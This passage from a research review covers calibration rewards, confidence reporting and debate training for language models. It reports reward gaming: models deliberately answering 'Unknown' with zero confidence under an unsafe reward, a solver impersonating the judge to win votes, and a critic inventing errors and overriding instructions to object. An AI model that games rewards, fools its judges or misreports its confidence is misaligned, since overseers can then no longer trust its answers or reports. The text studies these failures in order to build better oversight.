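The first condition makes the confidence report proper. The second follows from how the honest expected reward, pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), changes with p. Under a proper scheme, its slope is f(p) − g(p), the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, the slope is lowest near zero. So if being right is rewarded at least as much as being wrong near zero, the same holds at every confidence level.

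RLCR passes because f(0) and g(0) are both zero. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight, f(0) is −1 and g(0) is still zero. The honest expected reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher reward. With the log score at full weight, the wrong answer also earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues trained small models with these rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts. They also made HotpotQA harder by removing two texts at random from each question. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training.

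| Reward | Honest expected reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | p² | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
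| Brier penalty only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy altered questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. An overseer could easily miss this kind of failure, because the model still tries the easy questions and its confidence on the hard ones is accurate.

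Models didn't always learn the exploit in training. On another mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the penalty left accuracy on hard problems at 31.9 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent when only correctness was rewarded. A log score with a much smaller weight also did no visible harm, although it fails the condition at confidences below 1 in 203. The theorem identifies rewards that are safe to maximise, but it doesn't predict how soon a model will learn to exploit an unsafe one.

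Safe rewards can still lead to different errors. In tests by Tan and colleagues, models tended to be more overconfident when trained on safe rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence. In theory, the same report is best under every strictly safe reward, so these differences come from imperfect training.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's confidence before it works on a problem should reflect how often it solves similar problems. Its confidence afterwards can also take into account the answer it reached. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state both. They score the first against how often the model succeeds across its attempts at the same problem, and the second against whether the particular answer is correct.

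They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and ran a version of RLCR with the same training procedure. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The next table also includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the models hadn't trained on. Each cell gives calibration error, then accuracy.

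| Training reward | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 30B | GPQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211; 78.9% | 0.162; 83.3% | 0.609; 38.6% | 0.400; 59.9% |
| RLCR | 0.092; 78.6% | 0.029; 82.6% | 0.149; 38.7% | 0.130; 42.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.028; 78.0% | 0.022; 81.7% | 0.093; 38.2% | 0.025; 58.0% |

Both calibration rewards made the models' confidence much more accurate, usually with slightly fewer correct answers. The exception was the 30B model trained with RLCR, whose accuracy on GPQA was 17 points lower than with the correctness reward. Calibration was much worse on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5 per cent of the factual questions correctly. The 7B model's calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.546 with RLCR and 0.296 with CALIBER.

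A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, for example by always stating its average accuracy. One comparison method had an error of only 0.023 on mathematics with the 30B model, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With CALIBER, when one right and one wrong answer from the 30B model were compared, the right one had the higher confidence about 80 per cent of the time.

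Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. In theory, this doesn't change the best report before reasoning, because single outcomes average out to the success rate. It does change the best report after reasoning, because the model no longer gains by using what it has noticed about its own answer. The swap made little difference to the 7B model's calibration on mathematics, but it raised both models' calibration error on every set of questions from outside the training data.

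### Confidence at each step

An overseer of a claim tree wants to know which step is doubtful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asks an AI agent at every step how likely it is to complete its whole task, then scores each report against the final result. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in simulated households, text games and an online shop.

After training on recorded attempts, the agent gave higher confidence to a step from a successful attempt than to one from a failed attempt 68 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the environment, up from about half. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output was right 79 to 86 per cent of the time, because long attempts tend to fail. Some of the signal remained after Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors.

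In live training on the household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not drop. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, a skill closer to what an overseer needs to find a faulty branch.

One version of the training reward added 0.4c(1 − c) to a Brier-based score to stop the reported confidence c from collapsing to 0 or 1. With this term, the best report for an agent that believes a claim with probability p is (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent that believes 0.8 should report 0.71. An overseer who takes such reports at face value will underestimate the probability of likely claims and overestimate that of unlikely ones.

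Another approach is to ask a separate model which step is wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) of FuturixAI built a judge that gives a probability for each possible location of the first error. On a standard test it scored 0.772, compared with 0.722 for a model trained to check steps. Using the judge's probability that an answer is correct as a training reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, almost the same as training with the answer key. However, on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17 per cent were correct. The probabilities are the judge's, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model reports its own confidence honestly.

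### Combining confidence across agents

If two agents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, each with confidence 0.8, their combined confidence is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, assuming even prior odds and independent evidence. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that this calculation made pairs of debating models overconfident because the models partly repeated each other's evidence. They corrected for this by multiplying the combined log odds by a discount between 0 and 1. A discount of one half brings 0.94 back to 0.8, which treats the second agent's answer as adding no evidence.

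The experiments covered 30 pairs drawn from 14 open models, on science questions, reading comprehension, hate speech and the stance of short texts. Each agent kept its original answer unless the debate had raised its confidence enough, and the method then combined the two results. After a final adjustment for calibration, the average Brier penalty on reading comprehension was 0.132, compared with 0.154 for a single model and 0.174 after an ordinary debate. The method was competitive with ordinary debate in accuracy and avoided debate's large losses on the more ambiguous tasks.

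Elahi and colleagues fitted the thresholds and discounts afterwards, using questions with known answers, and the agents received no reward for their reports. A fitted discount can correct for shared evidence as long as the agents keep behaving the same way, but it wouldn't correct for an agent that began to exaggerate because its confidence now affected the group's decision.

### Debate training and a critic paid to object

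Apart from features such as Hathidara's extra term, the calibration rewards in these experiments gave models the highest expected reward for reporting their honest confidence, and reports were scored against answer keys or task results. The experiments show that such rewards can improve calibration on checkable questions. They don't test whether a model would stay honest if exaggeration won it approval. A direct test would add a known bonus b to the reward and see whether the model's reports rose by b/2. It could then vary a stake that the model learns about only from its instructions.

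*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In this experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who writes a critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice earns r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob earns 1 − r.

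These payoffs differ from those in the debate theorems. In prover-estimator debate, payoffs depend on errors in stated probabilities, and in Li and colleagues' protocol they depend on one randomly chosen leaf. In this experiment, neither player states a probability or splits the claim, and the judge votes on the whole answer. An estimator facing a correct answer loses least by conceding, but Bob earns more whenever he persuades the judge to reject a correct answer. The experiment therefore tests debate training in general, not the equilibria in those theorems.

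When Alice trained against the judge without Bob, she learned to fool it. She inserted remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30 per cent of the way through training she was doing this about 90 per cent of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob debated her, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and her accuracy held up. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the answer key.

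One version of Bob's instructions told him to judge solutions honestly, confirming correct ones and objecting only to real flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and he learned to quibble over the wording of problems. He ended up behaving as he did when told to argue against Alice. The payoff also overrode instructions in the opposite direction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more votes.

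These results suggest that training can make a model pursue reward even against its instructions, so instructing it to be honest is poor protection when misreporting is rewarded. But instructions are easier to override than a goal acquired in training, and Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild.

The benefits of debate also depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing long critiques that the judge found persuasive. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic also increasingly misled the judge.

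When the judge couldn't reason at length, a rebuttal from Alice helped preserve the judge's reliability and Alice's own accuracy, even though Bob often invented quotations and errors. The researchers also used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He improved only slowly, although separate training showed that he could learn to classify Alice's solutions accurately. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy. A critic able to identify a wrong answer can therefore gain little reward for objecting if the judge's votes don't reflect the quality of the objection.
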